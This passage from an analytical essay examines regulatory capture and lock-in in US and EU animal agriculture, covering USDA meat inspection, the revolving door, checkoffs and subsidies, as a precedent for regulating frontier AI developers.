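# Regulatory capture and lock-in in animal agriculture as a precedent for frontier AI regulation

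## What are regulatory capture and lock-in, and how can they be shown?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Lock-in occurs when past investment, law and habit make an arrangement hard to leave even when a better one exists. Scholars developed the two ideas separately, capture to explain the conduct of governments and lock-in to explain why markets settle on one technology and stay with it. Both ideas apply to old industries with close ties to the state, such as animal agriculture in the United States and Europe. Farm organisations and meat companies there have dealt with government departments, legislatures and universities for more than a century, and critics say the rules on meat reflect those dealings. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are much newer.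 Governments began to write binding rules for them (legal duties backed by a penalty) only in the 2020s, and the companies have lobbied over those rules from the start.

To judge whether animal agriculture is a useful precedent for frontier AI, we have to distinguish regulatory capture from things that resemble it. An industry that likes a rule may have shaped it to serve its own interests, but it may also have argued for the rule in good faith or had no role in it.

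### From Stigler to a working definition

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which attacked the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has, and Stigler listed four uses of that power that an industry may seek: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action on substitutes and complements (butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread), and price-fixing.

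Entry control was the most important part of Stigler's argument because it explained why industries so often ask for restrictions instead of money. Import quotas on oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Voters tolerate such schemes because voting on each one separately would take far too much time, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Small groups with a lot at stake also organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

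Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had a motive to seek low limits. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the average railway haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. This pattern fits the theory, but it fits equally well with legislators weighing farmers' needs and road damage without being lobbied. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence. They capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

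Stigler defended inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss mainly criticize that inference in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Following the economist Roger Noll, they argue that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Later assessments of Stigler tend to keep his insight but drop his universal claim. ProMarket's collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

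Dal Bó (2006), as paraphrased in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, defines regulatory capture as a process by which firms "influence and manipulate the decisions of the authorities" that supposedly supervise them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". By the time Dal Bó reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, the term had its own literature, with models of revolving doors (the movement of staff between regulator and industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure.

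The words "influence" and "manipulate" cover weakening rules as well as tightening them, which matters for both industries. Stigler was mostly thinking of firms that want regulation because it keeps rivals out, and that worry persists in the debate over rules that favour large incumbents. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or removed. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their conclusion to the same volume, they judge that corrosive capture is now probably considerably more common than the kind Stigler described.

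### Legislatures, agencies and what officials know

An industry can capture a legislature by using campaign money, votes, volunteer labour or the prospect of a later job to obtain a statute that serves it. Stigler's examples were mostly of this type. An industry can also leave the statute in place and influence the agency that applies it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public demand for supervision of the railways, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the Commission would lean further towards the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for generations as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one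 observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

The form of capture that is hardest to identify works through officials' information and outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak describes one version, cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does and favour it in the sincere belief that they are serving the public. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is more an outcome than a strategy, though industry tries to bring it about through non-material means such as prestige. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023), a study of digital trade provisions in international agreements, also gives a cultural account of how capture occurs. Capture can also occur through the experts an agency relies on. Moss and Carpenter report the economist Luigi Zingales's concern that special interests may have captured academic economists. If so, honest officials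 who follow expert advice would reach the same decisions as corrupt ones.

However, a regulator that depends on industry for information is not necessarily captured. Moss and Carpenter also draw on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in a complex enough field, a regulator pursuing the public interest may still have to rely on firms for specialised knowledge, and its decisions may look friendly to industry as a result. Those decisions may even be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

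### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss hold that anyone who alleges capture ought to supply three things:

1. A stated public interest, specific enough that a critic could show it to be mistaken.
2. A policy shift away from that interest and towards the interest of the industry.
3. Industry action and intent behind the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

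Benefit to the industry is not enough, and neither is motive, since nearly every firm has a motive to lighten its own regulation.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state law charges an agency with preventing lift accidents at reasonable cost. The agency inspects every lift once a year, and it estimates that the inspections prevent injuries worth $50 million a year and cost building owners $12 million. It then switches to inspecting every three years, which reduces the owners' annual costs to $8 million and the value of the injuries prevented to $40 million.

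The statute defines the public interest as the value of the injuries prevented minus the cost of preventing them. Critics should be able to dispute the valuation or this reading of the law. The policy shift lowers the net benefit from $38 million to $32 million and saves the owners money. To show action and intent, suppose letters reveal that the owners' association discussed the agency's injury estimates, drafted the three-year rule anyway, and threatened to have the agency's budget cut unless it adopted the draft. If the agency had planned to keep annual inspections until it received the threat, this would be a case of capture.

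With small changes, the story would no longer be one of capture. If the agency considers the association's draft but keeps the annual inspection, the association has lobbied and lost. If independent accident data show that modern brakes make yearly checks pointless, the benefit stays at $50 million, the cost still falls, and the agency has honestly agreed with the industry. If the legislature cuts the inspection budget to pay for schools, owners gain and the public loses, but the industry did not cause the change. If one owner bribes an inspector to pass a broken lift, that is corruption and a crime, but the rule and the way it is generally applied stay the same. Carpenter and Moss require that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" in the industry's direction. Bribery on a larger scale could produce capture, but they think that explicit purchase of influence is the exception in the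 United States.

The case is harder to classify if officials adopt the three-year rule in good conscience after reading only studies that the association paid for. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only with evidence that the association set out to shape the officials' views for its own gain and at public expense.

The finding of capture does not settle what to do about it. Moss and Carpenter separate weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where it is not. Let *B* be the benefit of a regulation, *K* its cost, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

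*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

In the lift case, with *η* at zero, the sum is 50 − 12 − 6 = 32. The capture is weak, and abolishing the inspections would cost the public another $32 million a year. The capture would be strong only if the loss from it exceeded $38 million a year.

Real cases rarely pass the test, on the evidence that Carpenter and Moss assemble. They think the closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler noted, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find proof of industry action and intent elusive. Moss and Jonathan Decker also reviewed the record of the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band, which later writers had attributed to the quiet influence of established broadcasters. They found essentially no evidence of such influence, and found that every major interest group,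 including listeners, had supported the decision. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, give the usual alternative explanations for policy that matches an industry's wishes. The industry may have received ordinary representation, or its interest may coincide with the public's.

The test requires proof of intent, but firms seldom write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may therefore miss real cases. They accept this because they think false alarms are currently far more common. The public interest is also hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well for a captured agency but badly for a captured legislature, whose statutes are themselves in dispute. In that case the analyst needs an outside measure, such as deaths,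 costs or the settled preferences of voters.

### Lock-in, and how it differs from capture

Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Within a few decades, a rival layout had little chance whatever its merits. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on the order of early events, some of them accidental. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for the superiority of the rival Dvorak layout was poor, so the keyboard may be a weak example, but lock-in can occur by the same mechanism elsewhere.

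W. Brian Arthur gave the mechanism a mathematical form in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Some adopters naturally prefer A and others B. Under increasing returns, each technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people use it. An adopter who prefers A gets *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B, where *a* is greater than *b*, *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters. This person will nevertheless choose B once

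*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

If the natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, even people who naturally prefer A will choose B once B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everybody chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. The same threshold applies to A, and the random order in which people arrive will eventually push one technology past it. Nobody can predict which one, and it may be the one that would have served people less well in the long run.

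Rules can behave in a similar way. Firms build plants to suit a rule, officials train to apply it, and courts accumulate decisions on it. Each year of this raises the cost of replacing the rule relative to keeping it. To show lock-in, an analyst must identify an alternative that would serve better if everyone could start afresh and explain the costs that stand in its way, but need not show that anyone intended the result.

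Capture can cause lock-in. Carpenter and Moss observe that once an industry has shaped a statute in its favour, other groups will find it extremely difficult to direct the agency back towards the public interest. In the lift case, after ten years of inspections every three years, the agency might have only a third of its old inspectors, and the owners might have maintenance contracts written around the longer interval. Returning to annual inspections would then cost much more than the original $4 million difference.

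Lock-in can in turn sustain capture, because firms that have invested in an arrangement have more reason to spend money defending it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal standard on cotton dust once they had met it, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss find this explanation plausible but the evidence for it weak. A rule may also survive because American institutions make any change hard, or because most people like it. Lock-in also makes capture harder to diagnose, because an official who rejects a reform as ruinously expensive may be repeating an industry argument that has become true.

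Some writers use capture and lock-in to argue for less regulation. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early AI statutes may lock in designs and entrench incumbents, and that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Empirical work on regulatory capture in AI is recent. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

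Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example is casting regulation as a handicap in a race with China. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Influence through academia came up in 10, and information management, which means withholding or selectively releasing facts about AI systems, came up in 9. The media came up in 7, as did the status of industry figures. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than their opponents.

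Most interviewees who worried about capture worried about corrosive capture, in which rules are too weak or absent. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had.

The study is a useful map of the channels that informed outsiders were watching in early 2024. Its counts record how many interviews raised a channel, after a prompt, in a sample that was not random. They do not measure how often companies use a channel or how well it works. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could say little about captured enforcement. The interviews bear mainly on the part of the three-part test that concerns industry action. They also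 expose a gap at the start of the test, because it is hard to say which way policy has shifted without an agreed public interest. Asked what AI regulation ought to achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came close.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), seven experts met weekly for over ten months and built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, elusion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The team then applied the taxonomy to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and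 France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

The coders found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters set. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none. The most frequent categories were influence on debate and elusion of law. In 49 articles, the coders found a narrative justifying the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

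There are two reasons to treat the data with caution. First, two people coded each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have settled on a different list. Second, the results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' pool and 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

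Birhane and colleagues say that they do not seek to quantify the extent of capture, and that their results do not address any link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Their categories are also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaches copyright or privacy law counts as an instance of elusion of law, although it may not have changed any rule or persuaded any official, and an ordinary lobbying campaign counts whether or not it succeeds. Each of the 249 instances is best treated as a lead for investigating industry action and intent, with a policy shift still to be shown. Birhane and colleagues nonetheless urge policymakers to treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in news reports cannot establish that.

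## What is the animal–industrial complex?

The animal–industrial complex is the network of companies, government bodies and research institutions that sustains the industrial use of animals. The term comes from critics of animal farming, and most people who use it would like the network to shrink. It is useful to other readers too, because it draws attention to regulators that were given the job of helping an industry, which theories of capture tend to overlook. In the United States, Congress made the same department responsible for inspecting meat and for helping farmers sell it. Theories of capture usually describe a regulator that starts out independent and is later won over by an industry.

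### From Noske to Twine

The Dutch anthropologist Barbara Noske devoted a chapter of *Humans and Other Animals* (1989) to the animal–industrial complex. She argued that modern animal production owed more to large financial interests than to farmers, workers or consumers. She included animal experiments as well as farming, and discussed the health of slaughterhouse workers and the effects on developing countries. But she never clearly defined the term, and few academics used it over the next two decades.

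In *Revealing the 'Animal-Industrial Complex'*, the sociologist Richard Twine (2012) tried to make the concept usable for research. He assumes that Noske was partly adapting the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed forces, government and arms makers that President Eisenhower warned about in 1961. Twine defines the animal version as a "partly opaque and multiple set of networks and relationships" between companies, governments, and public and private science. His definition also includes the markets, technologies, images and identities that go with these relationships.

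The animal–industrial complex is broader than "the meat lobby" because it includes the government as well as the organisations that lobby it. According to the Open University course *Why are nonhuman animals victims of harm?*, which uses Twine's definition, states subsidise livestock farming, for example, maintain the roads that carry animals to slaughter, and buy meat and milk for schools, hospitals and prisons. Some states have also run advertising for animal products. Britain set up a Milk Marketing Board in 1933 and an Egg Marketing Board in 1956, and the state-backed egg board used the slogan "go to work on an egg".

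The complex also includes suppliers that rarely appear in accounts of the meat lobby. Twine's main example is the companies that breed and sell genetic lines of farm animals. These companies fund university animal science departments and sometimes receive government money themselves. Drug companies are another. Until June 2011, a Pfizer subsidiary sold Roxarsone, an arsenic compound that made chickens gain weight and improved the colour of their meat. Twine reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company to stop after a carcinogenic form of arsenic was found in chicken livers.

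### Is the concept too loose to test?

The concept is so broad that it is hard to prove wrong. Twine writes that the vast majority of people are actors in the complex because they buy animal products. If a shopper and a slaughterhouse company both belong to it, almost any fact about food can count as evidence for it. The label is also easy to apply to plant-based foods. In *The vegan industrial complex*, the geographer Amy Trauger uses it for their producers and the harm their supply chains do to workers in poorer countries. Twine himself worries that the term has become "almost rhetorical" and warns that talk of a complex can suggest a conspiracy and exaggerate how much control anyone has.

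His remedy is to study particular cases, including which people in which company made a decision, who paid them, and which officials they dealt with. Others can then check each claimed link, for example by reading whether a law tells a department to promote beef, or by looking up an official's previous employer. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the concept less ambitious, because proving a dozen separate links does not prove that the whole network acts together, or that any one link changed a policy. For that we still need Carpenter and Moss's three-part test.

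### One department, two jobs

Congress founded the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in 1862 to gather useful knowledge about farming and share it with the public. In 1906 it made the department responsible for inspecting slaughterhouses. Today USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service supervises advertising for beef, pork and milk and buys surplus meat for food programmes. Another USDA agency, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), inspects the meat and approves its labels. Until 1994 both agencies answered to the same assistant secretary. Congress then created a separate under secretary for food safety, but that official still reports to the secretary of agriculture, whose department exists largely to help farmers.

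The department's two jobs, promoting the meat industry and regulating it, often require the same work, because contaminated meat frightens customers and foreign governments will not accept meat from a country whose inspectors they distrust. When the North American Meat Institute, the packers' trade association, gave an award to the head of FSIS, Alfred Almanza, in 2016, its chairman praised his work on food safety and credited him with opening markets in Japan, South Africa and elsewhere. He called Almanza "a tremendous advocate, supporter and chief regulator" for the industry, according to the institute's announcement in Perishable News' *Alfred Almanza Awarded Richard E. Lyng Award For Public Service* (2016). Few regulators would want to be called an advocate for the industry they regulate, but promoting the industry is part of the department's job.

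The jobs conflict when a safety measure costs more than it earns back in sales, or when the harm falls on people other than customers. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar double role until the mad cow disease crisis discredited it, and in 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. The United States has kept meat inspection within USDA. In July 2025, USDA announced a new head of FSIS and promised to put "Farmers First" by rolling back regulations and expanding market access (USDA, 2025).

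### Who moves between industry and department

The new head, Justin Ransom, had started his career at USDA and then worked for Tyson Foods, McDonald's and the meat supplier OSI Group. Many others have also moved between the industry and government. Richard Lyng, after whom the Meat Institute named its award, was president of one of its predecessors from 1973 to 1979 and later became Ronald Reagan's secretary of agriculture. Sentient, a news site critical of factory farming, points out that this happens under both parties. Tom Vilsack was secretary under Barack Obama until 2017 and again under Joe Biden from 2021. Between those terms he ran the US Dairy Export Council, which is funded mainly by a compulsory levy that USDA supervises.

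Almanza moved in the opposite direction, from regulator to industry. He had joined USDA as a meat inspector in 1978, and Food Business News' *Former U.S.D.A. food safety leader joins JBS* gives his retirement date as 31 July 2017. Within days, JBS, the Brazilian meat company, had made him its global head of food safety. Food Safety News' *JBS taps Almanza to lead its food safety program worldwide* (2017) noted that one of his last important decisions at USDA was to ban beef imports from Brazil, where JBS was the largest trader. An official courting JBS would have had good reason to avoid that decision, although the timing of his move looks bad. JBS was in the middle of a scandal over bribes to inspectors and had an obvious use for a respected regulator.

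The current under secretary for food safety, Mindy Brashears, is the best-documented case. A food microbiologist at Texas Tech University, she first held the post in 2020–2021. The Senate confirmed her for a second term on 18 December 2025 by 53 to 42, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Dr. Mindy Brashears Confirmed as Head of USDA-FSIS* (2025). Her financial disclosure, which appears in ProPublica's *Mindy Brashears*, shows that between the two terms she joined advisory bodies for Claxton Poultry in 2021, the Meat Institute in 2023 and Boar's Head in 2024. A consulting firm she owned with her husband grossed $1.1 million in the 18 months to June 2025, from clients including Nebraska Beef and Boar's Head. She also reported a stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million in a small meat processor.

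As far as the public record shows, Brashears has complied with the ethics rules. In a certificate filed in January 2026 under the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* programme, she stated that she had divested the consulting firm, although her agreement required only that it go dormant. She also agreed to stay out of matters involving recent clients unless authorised. She received one authorisation, dated 12 January 2026, for the Meat Institute. Sentient's *Big Meat's Ties to USDA Top Official Revealed* reports that the authorisation allowed her to join a discussion at the institute's board meeting.

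There is a reasonable case for appointing people like this. The law that created the post requires training or experience in food safety or public health, and people who know how *Salmonella* spreads through a slaughterhouse have generally spent time in one. Brashears told senators in her *2025 Senate Nomination Statement* that she had spent many days collecting samples in beef, pork and poultry plants. Boar's Head set up its advisory council after a listeria outbreak linked to its liverwurst killed ten people, so it had good reason to hire a microbiologist. Kedric Payne, an ethics lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told Sentient that government should not bar people with industry ties, but that they must take extra care to avoid helping their former organisations.

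### What the links did in 2020

Job histories show that officials had an opportunity, and the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the virus spread quickly along crowded slaughter lines, provide evidence of what they did with it. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained internal company emails from the period and published its findings in *How the Trump Administration Helped the Meatpacking Industry Block Pandemic Worker Protections* (2022). It counted more than 59,000 infections and at least 269 deaths among workers at five large companies in the pandemic's first year.

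State and local health departments wanted to close some plants or impose precautions, and the companies asked USDA to intervene. In one exchange, industry representatives called themselves "fortunate" to have USDA as their main regulator because it represented their interests in discussions between agencies. A lobbyist told a poultry executive that Brashears "hasn't lost a battle for us". In April 2020 Tyson's lawyers drafted an executive order to shield plants from local health rules and lawsuits, and the companies passed the draft to USDA officials. The order President Trump signed later that month adopted the themes of Tyson's draft and relied on the same statute, the Defense Production Act. The companies argued that closures would leave the country short of meat. Three days after Smithfield's chief executive gave that warning publicly, he asked industry representatives to issue a statement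 that there was enough meat to export.

Smithfield told Fortune that it had spent more than $900 million to protect workers and that it was appropriate to share its concerns with officials (*Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19*, 2022). Tyson said it had worked closely with both the Trump and Biden administrations.

This comes closer to passing the test for capture than most cases do. Workers' health is a clear public interest, and the draft order is direct evidence of industry action. Causation is less certain, because the White House had its own reasons to want full supermarket shelves in an election year and might have issued a similar order unprompted. The subcommittee's Democratic majority also chose which emails to highlight, and lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating their influence to clients. In mid-April another industry representative complained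 that health departments were closing plants and that "our friends at USDA" could not stop it. Still, the episode shows the double task at its worst. Other agencies were responsible for protecting plant workers, and USDA officials used their position to argue against those agencies.

### The checkoff system

In the United States, a checkoff is a mandatory levy on a commodity's producers that funds promotion and research for that commodity. Under a 1985 act, everyone who sells cattle in the country pays $1 a head. The money goes to state beef councils and to a national Beef Board, whose members the secretary of agriculture appoints from industry nominations. The beef checkoff paid for the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner". Pork, milk and eggs have their own checkoffs, as do some crops, including mushrooms and avocados.

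Congress barred the beef checkoff from using its money to influence "governmental action or policy", except to recommend changes to the programme itself. A lobbying organisation can still receive checkoff money for other work. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the checkoff's largest contractor, also lobbies in Washington with its members' dues, so it has to keep the two sets of accounts separate. After an outside audit in 2010 questioned some of its charges, it repaid more than $200,000. A checkoff can also help an industry without lobbying anyone. Emails released in 2015 showed the head of the American Egg Board, the egg checkoff created by federal law, looking for ways to keep an eggless mayonnaise called Just Mayo off the shelves of Whole Foods. Stigler included action against substitutes in his list of what industries want from the state.

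Ranchers were among the fiercest opponents of the beef checkoff. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), a group of them argued that the levy violated their free speech by making them pay for advertisements they disagreed with. They wanted to promote American beef, or certified Angus, but the checkoff promoted beef in general, including imports. The Supreme Court had struck down the mushroom checkoff on similar grounds in 2001, which gave them reason for hope.

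The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the advertisements were the government's own speech, which taxpayers have no right to opt out of funding. Congress had set the message, and USDA officials reviewed the wording of every advertisement and could reject it. Justice David Souter objected in dissent that the public had no way of knowing the message was the government's, since the advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted with the majority but would not call the advertisements government speech, because the government's dietary guidelines gave the public different advice. The checkoff survived because the Court accepted that USDA controls it. Its defenders therefore cannot call beef advertising a private matter, though they can fairly say that producers, not taxpayers, pay for it.

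### How much money is involved?

The fullest attempt to measure government support for the complex is *Public policies and vested interests preserve the animal farming status quo* (Vallone and Lambin, 2023). It compares US and EU policy from 2014 to 2020 on meat and dairy from animals, including the crops grown for feed, with policy on substitutes made from plants, by fermentation or from cultured animal cells. Five experts checked the list of policies. Vallone and Lambin found that public funding for animal products was about 800 times as large as funding for substitutes in the United States and 1,200 times as large in the EU. Lobbying spending on the animal side was 190 times as large in the United States and 3 times as large in the EU.

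The sums behind these ratios, in millions of US dollars, were as follows.

| | US, animal products | US, substitutes | EU, animal products | EU, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending per year | 10,727 | 13 | 33,620 | 29 |
| Of which research | 20 | 0.5 | 26 | 1 |
| Lobbying, total for seven years | 30 | 0.2 | 18 | 5 |
| Retail sales in 2019 | 234,491 | 4,180 | 328,391 | 5,018 |

The rounded lobbying totals for the United States give a ratio of 150, so the published 190 presumably comes from unrounded figures.

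The animal sector is far larger, so it would receive far more money even from a government that treated every product alike. Its retail sales were about 56 times those of substitutes in the United States and 65 times in the EU. Public spending came to 4.6 cents per dollar of animal products sold in the United States and 0.3 cents per dollar of substitutes. In the EU, the figures were 10.2 cents and 0.6 cents. Relative to sales, animal products therefore still received roughly 15 times as much support as substitutes in the United States and 18 times as much in the EU, compared with 800 and 1,200 times as much in total.

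Part of the remaining gap comes from how farm subsidies work. Nearly all the money goes to farmers, and a soya burger contains little farm produce relative to its price. In the EU, about 90% of direct payments did not depend on what a farm produced, so Vallone and Lambin had to estimate the animal share from surveys of livestock farms and the fraction of crops used as feed. They estimated support for substitutes similarly, from the fraction of subsidised crops that became ingredients. Much of the European total therefore reflects livestock's share of the farm economy rather than a decision to favour meat over substitutes.

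Research grants are a better guide to what governments chose to support, and they give a different result. Substitutes received about 3% of the research money, roughly twice their 1.5% share of retail sales. The US awarded 80% of its grant money for substitutes, and the EU 90%, in 2019 and 2020. The grants do not show that governments starved substitutes of funding, though one could still argue, as Vallone and Lambin do, that a young technology with possible climate benefits deserves much more than its market share.

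The lobbying figures need even more care. The animal side spent only about $4 million a year in the United States and $3 million in the EU, but these totals cover trade associations and non-profit groups and leave out food companies such as Tyson and JBS, as well as all campaign contributions. *The Escalating, Bloody Exploitation of Meat Workers Under Trump* (Plaza, 2025) reports that JBS gave $5 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, more than any other donor and more than either annual lobbying total. The Beef Board collected over $48 million in 2000 alone but could not legally spend any of it on lobbying.

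The US lobbying total for substitutes comes from one organisation, the Good Food Institute, which began lobbying only in 2018. The ratio of 190 is therefore mostly due to substitutes having almost no lobby for much of the period. In the EU, most of the money on the substitutes' side came from animal welfare groups, and that side spent about 18 times as much as animal farming relative to retail sales. The EU figures are less reliable, because registration was voluntary and nobody independently verified the entries.

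Vallone and Lambin also used software to sort lobbying reports by topic. Trade, animal issues and the environment came up most often, and the labelling of substitutes less often. American groups also tried to influence the national dietary guidelines. In 2015 the secretaries of agriculture and health announced that the guidelines were not the place to discuss sustainability, as the meat industry wanted. Vallone and Lambin treat such outcomes as support for their hypothesis that the industry actively obstructs change. Their data show that the industry tried to do so, but don't separate its influence from that of farm-state voters or of officials who agreed with it anyway.

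The subsidies are even harder to attribute to recent lobbying. Lobbying of $4 million a year seems too small to explain subsidies of $10.7 billion a year, and a large mismatch would remain even if lobbying by companies were included. US federal farm support dates from 1933 and the EU's Common Agricultural Policy from 1962, decades before convincing plant-based burgers were on sale. Lock-in explains the subsidies' survival more easily. Vallone and Lambin note that EU cattle producers got at least half of their income from direct payments, and that payments tied to production, which are more common in the United States, make farmers less willing to change what they produce.

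## How did slaughterhouse inspection shift from government to companies?

Capture is easier to look for in meat inspection than in farm subsidies, because inspection has changed several times since the 1990s and FSIS had to publish its reasons each time. Over that period, FSIS handed much of the work of checking meat to company employees. It also loosened the limits on slaughter line speeds, relying mostly on data from plants it had already exempted.

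### Inspecting every carcass

Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act in 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses. The largest packers had reason to accept it, since a government stamp reassured foreign buyers. Under the act, government inspectors must examine every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. They condemn any meat that is "adulterated", a legal term for diseased, filthy or otherwise unfit. In 1957 Congress passed a similar law for poultry.

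In a hog slaughterhouse, carcasses hang from a moving chain and pass inspectors who stand at fixed stations. Under the traditional method, inspectors cut open the lymph nodes below the jaw to look for signs of tuberculosis, feel the organs, and check the carcass for abscesses and faeces. Every hog has to be inspected, so the inspectors' pace limits the company's. To give inspectors enough time, FSIS capped the fastest lines, which had seven inspectors, at 1,106 hogs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. The cap also limited the pace for workers who cut meat on the same chain, but a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), is responsible for their safety.

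This method suited the diseased herds of 1906, but it does little against *Salmonella* or the dangerous strains of *E. coli*, which are invisible and carried by healthy-looking animals. A National Academy of Sciences committee urged FSIS to modernise in 1985, but reform came only after undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill and killed four children in 1993.

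### Plans written by the plants

In July 1996 FSIS required slaughterhouses and meat processors to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method the food company Pillsbury had developed in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe. Each plant writes its own plan, in which it lists the hazards at every stage of production, chooses the stages where it can control them, and sets a limit for each of those stages. Its employees take measurements, keep records, and correct the process when a measurement is outside the limit.

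A hog plant might decide, for example, that chilling is a critical point because bacteria multiply on warm meat. Its plan could require the surface of each carcass to cool to 4°C within 24 hours. An employee would check some carcasses on every shift and hold back any batch that missed the limit. The FSIS inspector would read the temperature records, watch the employee take readings and sometimes take a few of their own.

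Under company self-inspection, the company writes and runs its own safety checks, and the government verifies that it does so. Frontier AI developers now write many of their own safety tests in a similar way. The case for self-inspection was strong, because an inspector watching carcasses go by cannot tell that a chiller failed overnight, and the plant knows its own equipment best. Consumer groups supported the change, but small plants complained about the cost of the paperwork.

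But a plant could follow its plan and still produce contaminated meat if the plan was bad. Under the 1996 rule, FSIS would therefore test products for *Salmonella* and compare each plant's rate of positive samples with a limit for that type of meat. If a plant failed three sets of tests in a row, FSIS could withdraw its inspectors, which closes a plant because companies may not sell uninspected meat.

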